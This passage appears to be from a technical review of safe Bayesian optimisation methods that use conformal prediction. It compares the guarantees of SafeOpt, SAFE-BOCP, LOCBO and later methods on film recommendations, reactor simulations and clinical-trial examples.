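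The first test on real data used the same film ratings as the original SafeOpt experiment, with ten users and 100 recommendations each. A film was unsafe if the user rated it below 4. The norm of a user's rating function is unknown, so the researchers set $B = 3$ for SafeOpt, which then recommended some unsafe films. D-SAFE-BOCP kept the share of unsafe films within each target the researchers tested.

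But a recommender can also lower that share by repeating itself. The seed was one film the user had rated 4, the step size was 10, and suppose the target is 0.1 and the starting score is 0. If the first recommendation were unsafe, the published rule would then recommend the seed film ten times in a row. Those repeats count as safe trials, although no user would want them.

The second application was a simulated chemical reactor, with temperature and acidity as the two settings. The search maximised product yield, and a trial was unsafe if the selectivity, another percentage measure of the reaction, fell below the yield. Over 50 trials, P-SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level, while SafeOpt, again with $B = 3$, met it only when the noise was large.

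### Ten unsafe trials, or a 10% chance of any

Over 100 trials, a target rate of 0.1 permits ten unsafe trials in every run, although the count above limits SAFE-BOCP to nine. SafeOpt's guarantee with $\delta = 0.1$ permits a 10% chance that a run contains any unsafe trials, but doesn't limit how many. If all 100 trials were unsafe in one run out of ten and the other nine had none, the average would be ten unsafe trials per run, the same as the rate target permits.

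The two guarantees therefore limit different risks. A clinic that runs 100 trials on each of 100 patients could harm every patient several times and still meet the rate target. Under SafeOpt's guarantee, if $B$ and the kernel are right, the clinic should expect to harm at most ten patients, but possibly many times each.

A rate bound also doesn't account for how bad each violation is. SAFE-BOCP counts a setting just below the threshold the same as one that destroys the machine. Feldman and colleagues showed that online methods can control the average of any bounded loss, so a severity score from 0 to 1 could replace the yes-or-no error. The count above still works with such a score, provided the seed scores 0. But an average doesn't distinguish many mild violations from a few severe ones. A limit of 0.1 over 100 trials would allow nearly 50 events of severity 0.2, or nine of severity 1.

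This guarantee suits problems where a violation, such as an unpopular film, a spoiled laboratory batch or a small robot falling over, does little harm and the next trial can go ahead as normal. Counting violations requires only a yes-or-no report of each one, so the same method could in principle provide the bound that CrashPBO lacks when a search relies on crash reports, if the user knows a setting that never crashes. The guarantee makes no sense for a machine that one crash would destroy, because no later safe trials could bring down the rate.

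Drug discovery, one of Zhang and colleagues' motivating examples, is harder to judge. A company might accept mild side effects from ten compounds out of 100, but not liver failure from one. It would need a separate, much stricter safeguard against severe effects.

### Local intervals and safety relative to standard care

SAFE-BOCP uses the same $\beta$ for every setting, so violations in one region make the search more cautious everywhere. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Localized Online Conformal Prediction* (Kim, Zecchin and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar problem in ordinary optimisation, where intervals that are right on average can be far too wide in some regions and consistently wrong in others. Its method, LOCBO, corrects the intervals by different amounts in different regions and allows for noisy readings. LOCBO did better than earlier conformal methods on synthetic and real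 problems, but it calibrates only the utility and has no safety constraint.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026), by a different group, keeps SAFE-BOCP's update but changes what counts as unsafe. It considers trials of new treatments that must not do much worse than standard care. Each patient gets only one treatment, so nobody observes how that patient would have done on the other.

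Their method predicts the missing outcome from earlier data on standard care, then uses ordinary conformal prediction to put an upper limit on it. Suppose the model predicts that standard care would lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 points, with an upper limit of 14, and the user tolerates a shortfall of 2. The new drug then has to lower the patient's blood pressure by at least 12 points to count as safe.

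The upper limit is itself wrong with some probability $\epsilon$, so the search has to aim for a lower rate:

$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha - \epsilon}{1-\epsilon}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is about 0.04. With four estimated quantities, each with $\epsilon = 0.01$, it drops to about 0.01.

In tests on a chemical simulator and film ratings, the method kept violations below the target, while ordinary Bayesian optimisation far exceeded it. Most of the violations the method counted weren't real, because it compared each result with an upper limit. When the tolerance was small, the method often fell back on standard care. In a clinic, this wastes less than repeating a film does, because the patient still gets an established treatment.

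Avery and colleagues' theorem states that each trial is safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof doesn't establish this, because it relies on SAFE-BOCP's bound, which limits only the average violation rate over a run, so violations can cluster. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate isn't enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

### Controlling the risk in each round

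*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) applies to searches that choose their trials at random, and controls the risk in each round instead of the average over a run. It starts from a safe policy, a rule that picks actions with known probabilities and has an acceptable violation rate. A new policy may favour promising actions, but only up to a limit. If the limit is 5, an action that the safe policy picks 1% of the time can have a probability of at most 5%. The method uses data from the safe policy to choose the limit so that the expected risk stays below $\alpha$. In a task of designing biological molecules, moderate risk control even improved the results, because the search wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs.

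An expected risk of 0.1 could mean a risk of 0.05 for nine users in ten and 0.55 for the tenth, whose data happened to be misleading. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, therefore limit the probability that the risk in any given round exceeds $\alpha$. They also point out that the earlier guarantee requires exact weights for the past data, which take too long to compute as the data accumulate. Their own guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds, so for a search of a few dozen trials it is less useful than SAFE-BOCP's limit on unsafe trials, which holds for every run that meets its conditions.
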